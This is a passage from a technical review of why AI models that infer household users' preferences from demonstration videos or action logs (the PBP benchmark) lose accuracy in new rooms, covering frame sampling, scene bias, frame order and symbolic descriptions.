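PBP does not test movement, but a model could still link an object to its place in PBP. However, VLAs learn that link by training on the demonstrations, and none of these experiments moved the furniture after a VLM had inferred a preference from videos in its prompt.

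The table compares the effects of single changes. The figures are percentages of correct answers for Flamingo and of completed tasks for the robots.

| What changed | Study | What the model had learned, and from what | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of toys | Sumers and colleagues | A user's likes, from words and pictures in the prompt | Flamingo: 91 to 92 (aligned), 71 to 70 (arbitrary) |
| Colour, texture or size of objects | Singh and Kanjilal | Robot tasks, from training | π0.5: 97 to 96; RageVLA s1: 96 to 72 |
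| Objects trade places | Singh and Kanjilal | Robot tasks, from training | π0.5: 97 to 21; RageVLA s1: 96 to 59 |
| Distractors added or target moved | Zhang and colleagues | Robot tasks, from training | π0.5: 97 to 86; SmolVLA: 87 to 60 |
| Objects moved, after training on varied scenes | Ma and colleagues | Robot tasks, from training and a video in the input | ACT: 81 to 82 |
| Objects of the same kind that look different | Ma and colleagues | Robot tasks, from training and a video in the input | ACT: 81 to 68 |
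| Lighting | Ma and colleagues | One robot task, from training and a video in the input | π0.5 with video: 68 to 32 |
| Background | Ma and colleagues | One robot task, from training and a video in the input | π0.5 with video: 68 to 42 |

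## How video input can lose the action and keep the room

A VLM has to find the user's actions in PBP's videos before it can infer the user's preference. It discards most of what the camera recorded, and it is more likely to lose a two-second action than a kitchen that stays in view for two minutes. Nobody seems to have traced PBP's errors inside a model, so the evidence on how this happens comes from the design of video models and from experiments on other videos.

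### Sampling the frames

Xu and colleagues gave Gemini-3.1-Pro one frame of video per second. Suppose a user spends two seconds of a two-minute video washing an apple. About two of the 120 frames show the washing, while nearly all show the kitchen. If the apple, the gripper and the water fill a tenth of the picture in those two frames, the washing makes up 1/600 of the image area the model receives.

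LLaVA-NeXT receives 32 frames per video regardless of length, so the gaps between frames are wider in longer videos. The table shows how often a two-second wash would fall between two frames, if the frames are evenly spaced and the wash can start at any moment.

| Length of video | Frames for Gemini (showing the wash) | Gap between LLaVA-NeXT's frames | Chance that LLaVA-NeXT misses the wash |
|---|---|---|---|
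| 1 minute | 60 (2) | 1.9 seconds | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 120 (2) | 3.8 seconds | 47% |
| 5 minutes | 300 (2) | 9.4 seconds | 79% |

With three two-minute demonstrations, LLaVA-NeXT's sampled frames would show the washing in all three only about 15 per cent of the time. About 75 per cent of the time they would show it in just one or two, so a user who always washes fruit would look like one who sometimes does. No later step can recover a missing frame. But a wash is as easy to miss in a familiar room as in a new one, so sampling can lower accuracy in both without causing a drop from familiar rooms to new ones.

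### From pixels to the language model

An image encoder then cuts each frame into small square patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. *MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, an encoder that learned to match pictures with captions. A projection layer converts CLIP's output into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text, so the language model can handle patches and words together.

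CLIP recognises places largely by the objects in them. Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021), in *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, covered up the objects most typical of a scene, and the more they covered, the less confidently CLIP matched the picture with a description of the scene. They also cite a finding that models of this kind link verbs to pictures less well than other words. The encoder therefore has a good chance of capturing the sink and the apple but is less likely to capture the washing, especially since a single frame of an apple in a sink may not show whether someone is washing it or has just put it there.

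Many models also merge tokens to save computation. MASH-VLM produces some of its tokens by averaging over each quarter of the video. In the two-minute example, a quarter has 30 frames, so two frames of washing contribute a fifteenth of the average. If the camera holds still, the tiles behind the sink appear in all 30 frames. PBP's camera moves with the robot, so averaging would blur the room too. MASH-VLM offsets some of this loss by adding tokens for single frames and for the differences between neighbouring frames.

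Other encoders keep no such record of change. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, examined the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM. The encoder merges each pair of neighbouring frames with nearly identical filters, effectively averaging them, and then passes no information between pairs. It can register an apple on the counter, in the sink and on the chopping board, but only the language model can connect these views as one apple on its way to being cut.

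### Comparing the demonstrations

The language model relates tokens to one another through attention, which gives each token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Take three two-minute demonstrations, with six frames of washing and 354 other frames. If every frame has the same number of tokens, and the washing tokens score higher than the rest by Δ, their share of the attention is

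$$\frac{6e^{\Delta}}{6e^{\Delta}+354}$$

With equal scores, the washing frames get 1.7 per cent of the weight. To get half, they need a Δ of about 4.1, which gives each washing frame 59 times the weight of any other frame. A model can do this, but it needs some sign that those frames matter.

A repeated action can provide that sign if the model detects the repetition. When all three recordings come from one kitchen, the cupboards, the sink and the apple look the same in each, so the model can line up the episodes by their surroundings. When the recordings come from three different kitchens, the model loses this aid and has to match the washing itself, which may be one reason why demonstrations from several rooms are harder to follow.

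Current models are poor at combining information from separate frames. Sethuraman and colleagues replaced each frame of a video with four copies, each showing a different part of the picture, about a fifth of it, with the rest black, so that a viewer had to put the pieces together over time. On questions about the order of events, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74 to 8 per cent, while people kept 97 per cent of their correct answers. When the same pieces appeared side by side in one image, every model regained most of the accuracy it had lost, which suggests that the models struggle to combine frames rather than to cope with the black areas.

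A model may encode an action and still answer as if it had not. Sethuraman and colleagues distinguish signals that a model never encodes from signals that it encodes and then overrides with its expectations. To tell them apart, they trained simple classifiers on the internal state of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at six stages. An overridden signal is readable at the encoder and fades in the last layers of the language model. For camera movement, the classifier's accuracy was only 39 per cent at the encoder and 32 to 37 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the encoder had captured little of the signal in the first place.

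Researchers could run this test on PBP with LLaVA-NeXT and EILEV, which are open models, but not with Gemini, whose internal state is not public. The benchmark labels the action in every frame, so they could use a classifier to detect "wash" at each stage.

### The washing that Gemini left out

Xu and colleagues report that after demonstrations of "wash fruits before cutting", Gemini-3.1-Pro often skipped the washing when it planned directly from the videos. They think it responded to the prominent objects in view and missed the user's habit. They give no count and do not say whether the omission was more common in new rooms.

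Frame sampling is unlikely to be the cause here, because at one frame per second, any wash that lasts a second or more appears in at least one frame. Given the same videos, Gemini was also much more likely to include the washing step when it first had to state the user's preference. The washing may have reached the language model and been lost before the model wrote the plan. But the model could also have picked this preference without having seen much of the washing, because washing fruit before cutting it is common sense and the prompt for stating a preference lists all the possible ones.

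Gemini may also have detected the washing but not treated it as part of the task. The prompt for planning directly from the videos does not mention preferences, and a plan to cut the fruit without washing it still follows an instruction to prepare fruit.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, Gemini stated the preference as "the user goes to the sink before using the knife". This mentions a place and a tool, but not fruit or washing. It works for an apple in any kitchen with a sink, but a robot following it would also go to the sink before slicing bread.

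### Guessing the action from the room

Video models often infer what a person is doing from where the person is. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019), Choi and colleagues tried to reduce this scene bias in action recognition, but the bias persists in much larger models.

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tests models on videos in which a person doing one thing appears against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. The model chose among five labels: the person's action, the action that belongs to the background, and three random ones. InternVL3-78B, a large open VLM, chose the person's action 45.7 per cent of the time and the background's action 48.4 per cent. The background's action therefore accounts for 89 per cent of its errors, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly over the four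 wrong labels. The larger model was better at recognising the person's action than the version with 8 billion parameters, which chose it 40.3 per cent of the time, but the two chose the background's action about equally often (48.8 per cent for the smaller model).

When Zhou and colleagues increased the number of frames, InternVL3 chose the person's action more often and the action suggested by the background less often. Adding frames cannot help much when the action occupies two frames out of 120.

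The bias also depends on the place. CLIP was given only the middle frame of each video and chose among 400 labels. When the background came from videos of cutting pineapple, it never identified the person's action correctly, and it predicted "cutting pineapple" 70 per cent of the time. When the background came from videos of ballet or clarinet playing, which can happen almost anywhere, it never predicted the background's action. Kitchens are more like the pineapple backgrounds because they are associated with particular actions.

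*MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about actions that did not occur in a video. Each question has a positive and a negative form, so a model that always says yes scores 50 per cent. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66 per cent when the absent action was rare in the kind of room shown and 49 per cent when it was among the most common there. Objects had a stronger effect. The model scored 57 per cent when the absent action was one that people seldom perform with the object in view, and 23 per cent when it was one they usually perform with it. That fits Xu and colleagues' remark about prominent objects better than it fits a bias towards the room.

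Some of this apparent scene bias may be a bias towards common actions in general. Among actions frequent in a given room, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67 per cent on those characteristic of that room, but only 42 per cent on those that people do everywhere. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model checks the video for distinctive actions but treats ordinary ones, such as picking something up, as present by default.

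All of these errors add an action that did not happen, whereas Gemini left out one that did. Chen and colleagues cut from videos the step that usually comes before or after an action. Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 34.5 per cent on whether the missing step was there, so it usually answered that it was. A model with that tendency might report washing that never took place. The same tendency could explain Gemini's omission only if the knife and the board suggested cutting so strongly that the model ignored the sink.

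Zhu, Huang and Zhao provide better evidence of omissions in *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on detailed descriptions of actions, and human raters found that the model mentioned only 70 per cent of the actions in a video. Zhu and colleagues argue that a scene is easier to link to a caption than a short movement because the scene persists from frame to frame, so a model in training can lower its error by guessing the action from the scene. To break this link, they placed clips of an action among unrelated background clips. They also rewarded the model for attending to relevant parts of the video. Together, these changes raised the share of actions mentioned to 76 per cent and lowered the rate of invented actions from 29 to 20 per cent.

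The evidence for another proposed explanation is weaker. Bae and colleagues argue that models confuse actions with scenes partly because their language models mix spatial and temporal information, and they designed MASH-VLM to keep the two separate. They tested it on videos of people in unusual places, such as boxers in a library, and of empty places, such as a snowy mountain. A model had to accept the right label and reject a plausible wrong one, so guessing would give 25 per cent. MASH-VLM was much better than older models at identifying the place (80 per cent, against 51 for the next best) and at recognising that nobody was there. But it scored only 38 per cent on identifying actions in unusual places, below two older models that scored 42 and 44.

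This scene bias comes from training, so a model has it in every home. The model should make errors whenever a user does something unusual for the room, such as putting fruit on a bed, whether the room is familiar or new. The bias could still contribute to lower performance in new scenes. If the model misreads an action in one kitchen, it will probably misread it the same way in all three recordings made there, so the recordings will still agree. When the recordings come from three different rooms, the model may make a different mistake in each and find no pattern.

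### Losing track of the order

Gemini's large loss in new scenes came at the sequence level, so a poor sense of order is an obvious possible cause. Researchers usually test for this by shuffling the frames. LLaVA-OneVision kept more than 82 per cent of its accuracy on nine video benchmarks after shuffling, according to *What Happens When* (2025). This may be due more to the benchmarks than to the model, because many of their questions can be answered from a single frame.

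Other tests used tasks where order seems more useful. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37 per cent of questions from CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos, with the frames in order, 40 per cent with the frames shuffled and 17 per cent with no frames at all. The model clearly benefited from seeing the frames, but not from seeing them in order. With only 105 questions, the test could have missed a modest benefit, though 38 of 41 such comparisons, some of them on real videos, found no reliable advantage for the true order. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), shuffling made little difference to LLaVA-NeXT-Video or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but networks built for recognising emotions from video performed much worse, so the order contained useful information that the VLMs made little use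 of.

But VLMs can use frame order when a question depends on it. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) separated the questions in one benchmark by type. Shuffling the frames lowered Qwen3-VL's score by about 30 percentage points on questions about the order of events, but by only 1 point on questions about which action happened. A simple classifier could barely read the order of the frames from the early layers of Qwen3-VL-4B's language model (a score of 0.27), but could read it well by layer 20 (0.84). The model works out the order in its middle layers, which makes sense if the encoder handles frames almost separately.

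Models with similar scores can get the order of events from different sources. Each frame has a number marking its position in the input. Rahman reversed the frames of some videos but kept each frame's original number. Qwen3-VL mostly described the events in reverse, as the pictures showed them, while Molmo2, another open VLM, described them in their original order, matching the numbers. Because position numbers are the same in every room, a model like Molmo2 should keep track of the order as well in a new room as in an old one, although it may have more trouble recognising the events.

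Models also make errors because they expect events to happen in their usual order. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 79 per cent on the original clips and 56 per cent when they ran backwards. On the reversed clips, 75 per cent of its errors were the correct answer for the forward version, compared with about 37 per cent if the errors had been random. Sethuraman and colleagues rearranged the steps in cooking videos and asked which came first, which came last and what order the steps followed. People were right 95 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 16 per cent. Across this test and two others that used blank or unrelated videos, 68 per cent of Gemini's errors matched the recipe's usual order.

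Some preferences in PBP concern the order of tasks, such as cleaning after cooking, which a particular user might reverse. If models default to the usual order, they should do worse on users who depart from it. Xu and colleagues report accuracy for the sequence level as a whole, which would hide such a difference.

In the same-scene condition, Gemini was about as accurate at the sequence level as at the option level, so it handled order about as well as placement. A weakness at order alone would have lowered its accuracy there too. To explain the loss in new scenes, the weakness would have to combine with something about the room. For example, if the user goes to the sink and then to the shelf in every recording of one flat, a model could learn that series of places more easily than the series of tasks. With recordings from three flats, it has to recognise cleaning and tidying wherever they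 happen. But the text models also lost accuracy at the sequence level, even though their logs list every action in order, so a poor sense of order may explain only part of Gemini's loss.

### Copying an example or following the text

A model could also copy whichever demonstration looks most like the test instead of inferring the preference. This would work well in the room where it watched the user and badly elsewhere, and PBP was designed to detect that drop in performance. Huang and colleagues found that VLMs copy answers from the examples in their prompts. But PBP's demonstrations are unlabelled, so a model that has to name the preference has no answer to copy. Copying is a better explanation for bad plans, such as the incomplete ones in the "fruit on the bed" case.

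A weaker form of copying could still affect how the model names preferences. If the model gives most weight to the recording that looks most like the current scene, it may name a habit that the user has but that the new instruction doesn't call for. Researchers could check for this in the existing results by counting how many wrong answers name another preference from the same demonstrations. Misread actions should produce fewer such errors.

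A model can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the recordings, answering from the text of the prompt. Dos Santos and colleagues found that VLMs attended mostly to the text of their examples. Sethuraman and colleagues replaced a single video with ten seconds of black frames but kept a question about the steps of a recipe. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the option for a blank video 9 per cent of the time and otherwise named a step or a sequence. With 45 seconds of black frames, it chose that option only 1 per cent of the time.

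Answers based only on the text should be equally accurate in every room, because the list of preferences never changes and the instruction does not depend on where the user recorded the videos. Gemini-3.1-Pro does much worse in PBP without the demonstrations, so it cannot be relying on text alone. But that result does not show whether it uses the actions in the videos, the rooms, or both.

Changing one part of the PBP demonstrations and leaving the rest alone would answer this, but nobody seems to have published that experiment. The videos come from a simulator, and Xu and colleagues provide instructions for rendering more, so researchers could record the same actions with different walls, floors and furniture covers. They could also keep the room and cut the seconds in which the user washes the fruit. If Gemini still produced "wash fruits before cutting", that answer would have to come from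 the rest of the recording or from common sense.

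## Why symbolic descriptions carry over, and where they fail

A text log of a user's actions doesn't describe the wallpaper, so a model that works only from the log cannot mistakenly learn the wallpaper as part of the user's preference. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why their text models lost less accuracy than Gemini in new scenes. The explanation holds only if the symbols are correct in the new room and include whatever the preference is about.

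### The invariance argument

Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, define an abstraction function α, which takes a state of the world and returns the facts that hold in it, such as "the apple is on the table". A rule usually depends on only a few of these facts. Let α_R(s) be the facts about scene *s* that rule *R* uses. Since *R* computes its answer from those facts alone, two scenes that agree on them get the same answer:

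$$\alpha_R(s)=\alpha_R(s')\;\Rightarrow\;R(s)=R(s')$$

Two rooms rarely contain the same objects, so the comparison has to ignore their names. Yang and colleagues replace each object with a variable that keeps only its type, which lets them compare attempts at one skill with different objects. Here is the same step for the rule "if an object is a fruit, place it on the bed", in two invented rooms:

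| | User's flat | Holiday home |
|---|---|---|
| What the camera records | An orange on a sunlit wooden counter; a bed with a striped cover at the far left | A grape on a steel table under a lamp; a white bed on the right |
| Facts the rule uses | The orange is a fruit; bed 1 is a bed | The grape is a fruit; bed 2 is a bed |
| The same facts without names | *x* is a fruit; *y* is a bed | *x* is a fruit; *y* is a bed |
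| Answer | Place *x* on *y* | Place *x* on *y* |

The calculation does not use the striped cover, the light or the position of the bed, so they cannot change the answer. The rule does not apply to a pencil in either room, because a pencil is not a fruit.

The argument applies to a rule that a model already has, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learned the right one. Text leaves out some scene-specific cues but can contain others, and it doesn't help a model choose among the regularities it records. In the 2026 experiments, the text models also received scene graphs, which list the objects in a room and how they relate to one another. If every fruit in the demonstrations starts on a counter, a model could learn "things from the counter go on the bed" instead of the rule about fruit. Both are rules over symbols and are equally invariant, so the counter rule would give the same wrong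 answer in every new room with a counter.

### Correct symbols and the right vocabulary

A robot must estimate α from camera images. If it mistakes the grape for a marble, it will leave the grape on the table no matter how well it has learned the rule.

Small reading errors also add up. The log of the first "fruit on the bed" demonstration has twelve entries. If a robot reads each entry correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole log right 54 per cent of the time, and three logs of that length right 16 per cent of the time. Not every error matters, and a language model may still give the right answer despite an odd entry. But a robot that guesses "wash" whenever it sees a sink would write its scene bias into the log, and a model reading only the log could not detect the mistake.

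Symbolic descriptions also fail when their vocabulary omits a distinction the user acts on. If two scenes yield the same symbols but the user would act differently in them, no rule over those symbols can be right in both. For example, a user might keep green bananas in a bowl and put brown ones in the fridge. If the log records only "banana", this habit looks random even with perfect perception.

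Even in the fruit example, the log includes the words "orange" and "apple" but never "fruit", so the language model has to supply the category from its training. One of the older PBP results suggests how much this knowledge contributes. Xu and colleagues gave action sequences to DAG-Opt, a method that learns how preferences depend on actions and contains no language model. It named 12 per cent of preferences correctly, against 70 per cent for Llama3-8B, which also worked from action sequences. The two methods differ in many ways, but the result shows that clean symbols are not enough on their own.

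### Why PBP's text models are an upper bound

Xu and colleagues describe their text models' performance as an approximate upper bound because the simulator supplies perfect symbols. The text models' lead over the video models therefore comes partly from perfect perception and partly from abstraction, and only the part due to abstraction suggests that symbols help a preference carry over.

A third kind of input would separate the effect of misperception from the effect of abstraction. Researchers could have a VLM write a log of each video, then give the same VLM that log without the video. The gap between its accuracy with the true log and with its own log would measure how much misperception lowers accuracy. The gap between its accuracy with its own log and with the video would show whether abstraction helps even when the log contains mistakes. Testing all three inputs in both the same-scene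 and new-scene conditions would show which of these gaps grows when the room changes.

The bound is only approximate because a log can also contain less than the video. If a user cares how full a cup is, a video model could see the level, but a text model given only the word "pour" would have to guess. The main experiments leave out such action-level preferences, which favours text.

An accurate log also helps less when the model has to plan. In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues asked models to write a plan directly from the demonstrations and counted how many actions someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct it. At the option level, where correct plans averaged 15.8 actions, GPT-4's plans from text needed 12.2 corrections and GPT-4V's plans from video needed 15.6. At the sequence level, where correct plans averaged 35.9 actions, they needed 27.9 and 33.8. GPT-4 had a perfect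 record of what the user did and still wrote mostly wrong plans, so its errors must have arisen after perception.

### Why the text models still lose accuracy

If GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-pro had learned each preference as a rule over the right categories, their sequence-level scores should not have dropped nine or ten points in a new room. Misperception cannot explain this drop, and nobody seems to have tested the other explanations, so the following are hypotheses.

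The models may match object names instead of kinds of object, since the same names recur in every log from the same scene. PBP also gives every object a unique identifier from the simulator, which would make matching even easier if the models' input includes it. The logs that Xu and colleagues print for the fruit case have only plain names such as "orange".

Familiar scenes may also make the order of tasks easier to find. In one room, "cleaning" may always mean wiping the same table, while in three rooms it may mean wiping a table, washing a pan and dusting a shelf. Sequence-level plans are also more than twice as long as option-level ones, so they contain more to compare.

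A new layout could also change the actions themselves. If the plates are on an open shelf in one kitchen and in a closed cabinet in another, the second log has an extra step for opening the cabinet. The two logs then look less alike, even though the preference is the same.

These ideas are easy to test in text, because researchers can edit a log without rendering a new video. In the same-scene logs, they could change the apple to a pear in one and a plum in another. If accuracy fell to about the new-scene level, repeated names would explain most of the difference between same-scene and new-scene accuracy. They could also replace the names in the new-scene logs with categories, such as "fruit 1". If accuracy recovered, the problem would be recognising what different objects have in common.

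### Reading symbols from a camera

Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, tested what happens when a robot has to read its own symbols. Their simulated robot did household tasks such as sorting books and putting away groceries, and it saw only what its camera showed. GPT-4.1 served as the VLM in three different roles:

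- **Planner:** it looks at the image and writes the next actions.
- **Symbol reader:** it decides whether each relevant fact is true or false, and a conventional planning program works out the actions.
- **Probabilistic reader:** it gives each fact a probability, and the planning program looks for actions that work in all the likely situations.

The probabilistic version, which they call RoVLaP, asks the VLM a question about each fact, such as whether a cabinet is open. The VLM can answer "true", "false" or "null", which means that the image doesn't settle the matter. If "null" is the most likely answer, the fact gets a probability of 0.5. Otherwise its probability *p* is the share that "true" has of the combined probability of "true" and "false". The system then adds the log odds of *p* to the log odds of its earlier belief β:

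$$\ln\frac{\beta_{\text{new}}}{1-\beta_{\text{new}}}=\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A "null" answer adds zero, so the belief doesn't change. If the belief starts at 0.5, two images that each give a probability of 0.7 raise it to 0.84. The system then lists the most likely combinations of facts until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and looks for one plan that reaches the goal from every combination on the list.

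Two cases show why this helps. In the first, a radio stood behind the robot's empty gripper, and the VLM misclassified the robot as holding a book. The symbol reader relied on this error, so its plan would have sent the robot to the shelf with nothing to put there. RoVLaP produced a plan that would work whether or not the robot was holding the book. In the second, a bowl was inside a closed cabinet. The VLM used as a planner tried to grasp the bowl directly and failed, while RoVLaP opened the cabinet first.

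| | Simple tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: planner | 20.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| Success: symbol reader | 40.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Success: probabilistic reader | 86.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Valid first plan: symbol reader | 40.0% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Valid first plan: probabilistic reader | 66.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% |

The percentages match 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials. If those were the trial counts, the planner succeeded 7 times in 38, the symbol reader 9 times and the probabilistic reader 27 times. Turning images into symbols made almost no difference by itself, and nearly all of the gain came from tracking how uncertain the symbols were. The symbol reader failed every hard task, but with only nine trials, the difference between three successes and none could easily be chance.

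On medium and hard tasks, the two readers' first plans were valid equally often, so RoVLaP's advantage must have come after the first plan. Azran and colleagues explain that a VLM's answers can change sharply from one image to the next, so a robot that treats each answer as correct replans constantly. On hard tasks, the symbol reader called the planning program about ten times per trial, compared with about twice for RoVLaP.

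Averaging over images helps only if the errors vary from image to image. Azran and colleagues prove that the system's belief will eventually support a correct plan if the VLM gives the true answer the higher probability in every image that shows the fact. A systematic error breaks this assumption. If the radio looks like a book from every angle and the VLM gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7 each time, five images raise the system's confidence in that answer to about 99 per cent. Scene bias is an error of this kind, since the sink that suggests washing stays in view from frame to frame.

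These tasks had fixed goals, and the robot only had to recognize the current state of the room. To infer a preference, it would also have to work out what the user did from several minutes of video.

### Preferences as programs

*SYNAPSE* (Modak, Patton and colleagues) learned preferences from images and tested them in a different place, though outdoors. A user drives a robot to a good spot with a joystick and explains the choice, for example that the spot is on the pavement, far from people and cars, and not in the way. A language model turns the explanation into a program with the numbers left blank. "Far from the car" becomes a comparison between a measured distance and an unknown threshold. A solver then picks the thresholds that fit the most demonstrations. Image models find the pavement, people and cars in each new picture.

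Modak and colleagues labelled 815 images from around a university campus for three preferences: where a robot should pull over in an emergency, where a taxi should drop someone off, and where to park. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the area each system marked as good overlaps with the labelled area. The first number is from the training region and the second is from a different region.

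| System | Emergency stop | Taxi drop-off | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNAPSE | 76.3 → 74.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 66.9 → 62.8 |
| NS-CL, which learns concepts as neural operators | 69.6 → 63.7 | 70.4 → 64.0 | 43.7 → 45.2 |
| DinoV2, an image network | 60.9 → 51.2 | 72.2 → 59.1 | 62.0 → 52.8 |
| SegFormer, an image network with depth data | 67.8 → 56.1 | 70.7 → 52.4 | 65.7 → 50.0 |
| GPT-4V | 29.0 → 33.9 | 38.3 → 39.1 | 42.2 → 39.8 |

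SYNAPSE lost 2 points on average in the new region, against 11 for DinoV2 and 15 for SegFormer. The two image networks also had far more training data, for example 224 images for the emergency stop where SYNAPSE had 29 demonstrations. GPT-4V hardly lost anything either, but it had no training on either region, so both were equally new to it. (In their text, Modak and colleagues give the best rival's score for emergency stops in the new region as 57.4, but their table shows 63.7 for NS-CL. SYNAPSE leads either way.)

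This is good evidence that a preference written in symbols can still apply in a new place, even when a system has to read the symbols from photographs. Both conditions held because people worked to meet them. The users' explanations named the features that mattered, so the system did not have to find them among everything that stayed constant in the demonstrations. General image models were so poor at recognising types of ground that Modak and colleagues trained their own. In PBP, by contrast, users do not explain their preferences.

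### Concepts that carry over to new tasks

Which symbols a system uses matters as much as whether it uses them. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) interviewed five older adults on 74 to 85 household tasks each. For every task, the participants said whether a robot should do it now, do it later, remind them or leave it alone, and why. The researchers then tested whether a system could predict these answers for new tasks from text descriptions, so the results did not depend on vision.

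TAACo is a system that describes each task by abstract concepts, such as how fragile an object is or how mundane a chore is. GPT-4 scores how well each concept fits, and a small network trained on one person's answers predicts what that person wants. With 40 answers to learn from, TAACo was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for a version that received the wording of the task without the concepts.

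Patel and Chernova also tried explicit rules about concrete things, such as "if an electric drill is involved, leave it alone". These rules are also symbolic and invariant, but they rarely applied to a new task. A rule about apples, for example, applies in every room with apples but doesn't cover grapes. The rule-based system was right 46 per cent of the time, mostly because its default answer happened to be correct when no rule matched.

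TAACo's mistakes illustrate both conditions. GPT-4 misread a symbol when it labelled pots as involving an open flame, and as a result TAACo would not put pots on a shelf. When Patel and Chernova corrected the concept scores using the participants' explanations, accuracy rose to 89 per cent. This figure probably overstates the effect of misreading, because the explanations also hint at which concept decides each task.

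Some of these readings depend on the person, such as whether "being particular about food" applies to cake batter. One participant wanted the robot to mix the batter, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it alone. The meanings of "close" and "far" in SYNAPSE also depend on the person, so Modak and colleagues fit the distances to each user.

Other mistakes came from a missing symbol. One participant was happy for the robot to pour oil into a pan on the stove but never wanted it to turn the stove on. TAACo lists the stove as an object in both tasks but has no symbol for the stove's role in each.

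### Noticing that a symbol is missing

A robot that detects that its vocabulary is too small can try to extend it. SkillWrapper does this for a robot's skills, such as stacking one object on another. The robot starts with no predicates (symbols for facts about a scene) and no knowledge of when its skills work. It tries them out and looks for two attempts that its current predicates describe identically, although one succeeded and the other failed. A foundation model (a large pretrained model) then examines both attempts and proposes a new predicate that might explain the difference. The system keeps the predicate only if it helps to explain the attempts recorded so far, so a single misread image does not determine what is added.

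The same method could work for preferences. If the user puts one banana in a bowl and another in the fridge, and the two logs are otherwise identical, the robot has evidence that it is missing a word, perhaps "ripe". But Yang and colleagues assume that the robot can observe whether each attempt succeeded. A robot that puts the wrong banana in the fridge gets no such signal unless the user objects, and three demonstrations may not include a pair like the two bananas.

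A fixed vocabulary makes it hard to see which preferences a symbolic description leaves out. In *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) argue that converting preferences into the predicates of a planning program often sacrifices their diversity, but they do not measure the loss. PBP cannot measure it, because its preferences come from a list that its designers wrote in words.

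### Preferences about appearance

The strongest case against symbolic descriptions comes from preferences about how things look. In *DegustaBot*, Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied how people set a table. They argue that describing such a task only in language leaves out important visual information, and that people find these preferences hard to put into words.

The first test used simulated users who wanted, for example, only red tableware in a certain arrangement. The models saw pictures of tables that the user had set, then chose from a stock of objects shown either as pictures or as a text list. GPT-4o, the best of the three models, chose the right objects more often from pictures than from the list, even though the list gave each object's colour and material and could easily express "all red". It may have done worse with the list because it had to match a fork in a photograph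 to a written entry, whereas with pictures it could compare one picture with another. The difficulty could therefore lie in reading the symbols rather than in what they left out.

A study of real users gives better evidence that symbolic descriptions lose information. Newman and colleagues had 199 people set on-screen tables with 125 objects, then shifted and rotated the pieces and asked how acceptable the result was. When the displacement was below 0.01 on their scale, about 73 per cent of people found the changed table nearly as good as their own. At 0.05 only a third did, and at 0.10 a fifth did. A description such as "fork to the left of the plate" could be true of all these tables.

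Pictures keep the visual detail, but that is clearly not enough for a model to understand a person's taste. After seeing four of a person's tables, GPT-4o picked exactly the right object only 9 per cent of the time. If it already knew whether the person wanted a fork or a cup, guessing would be right 4 per cent of the time, since there were 25 of each. These models are from 2024, and current ones may do better.

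Words can describe much of a room's appearance if the vocabulary has terms for it. *PreferenceScene* (Noh, Lee and Kang, 2026) presents a system that designs a room for a user with hidden preferences about things like walls, lighting and fabrics. The system shows the user a room, gets a few sentences of feedback and tries again. Its estimate of the user's taste is a list of short texts, one for each attribute of the room, such as "pale oak planks" for the floor.

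Noh and colleagues compared PreferenceScene with five published systems that mainly choose and place furniture and have little or no control over surfaces, lighting or textiles. Even when these systems received the hidden preferences as text, their rooms showed at most 47.8 per cent of them, because most of the systems had no way to apply a preference such as amber lamplight. PreferenceScene reached 59.4 per cent with the same information. A VLM judged the rooms by answering multiple-choice questions about pictures of them, and random answers would score 21.4 per cent.

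An open vocabulary also helped. PreferenceScene starts with twelve candidate values for each aspect of the room but can write a new one when none fits the feedback. Only about one in six of its final values was new, but in Noh and colleagues' test on dining rooms and offices, blocking new values lowered its score from 56.5 to 48.4 per cent for users who had stated none of their preferences.

The benchmark gives verbal descriptions one advantage. A language model wrote each hidden preference as a choice from a fixed set of values, so every preference fits into a short phrase. Some people in the table-setting study may have had preferences that can't be put so briefly.

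A richer vocabulary also brings back scene-specific cues. In PBP the colour of the wall is a distraction, but for someone decorating a bedroom it is the preference, so a designer can't choose one set of details to discard in every case. Suppose a text description includes 80 yes-or-no facts about a room's appearance, each true of half of all rooms and independent of the others. About 40 of them will be true in the user's flat, and therefore in all three recordings made there. If the recordings came from three different rooms, about 10 facts would still be true in all three by coincidence, and any of these could be mistaken for part of the preference. Noh and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving every system a list of the ten attributes that mattered to the user. A household robot would have to work out that list from the demonstrations.

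## Ways to make an inferred preference carry over

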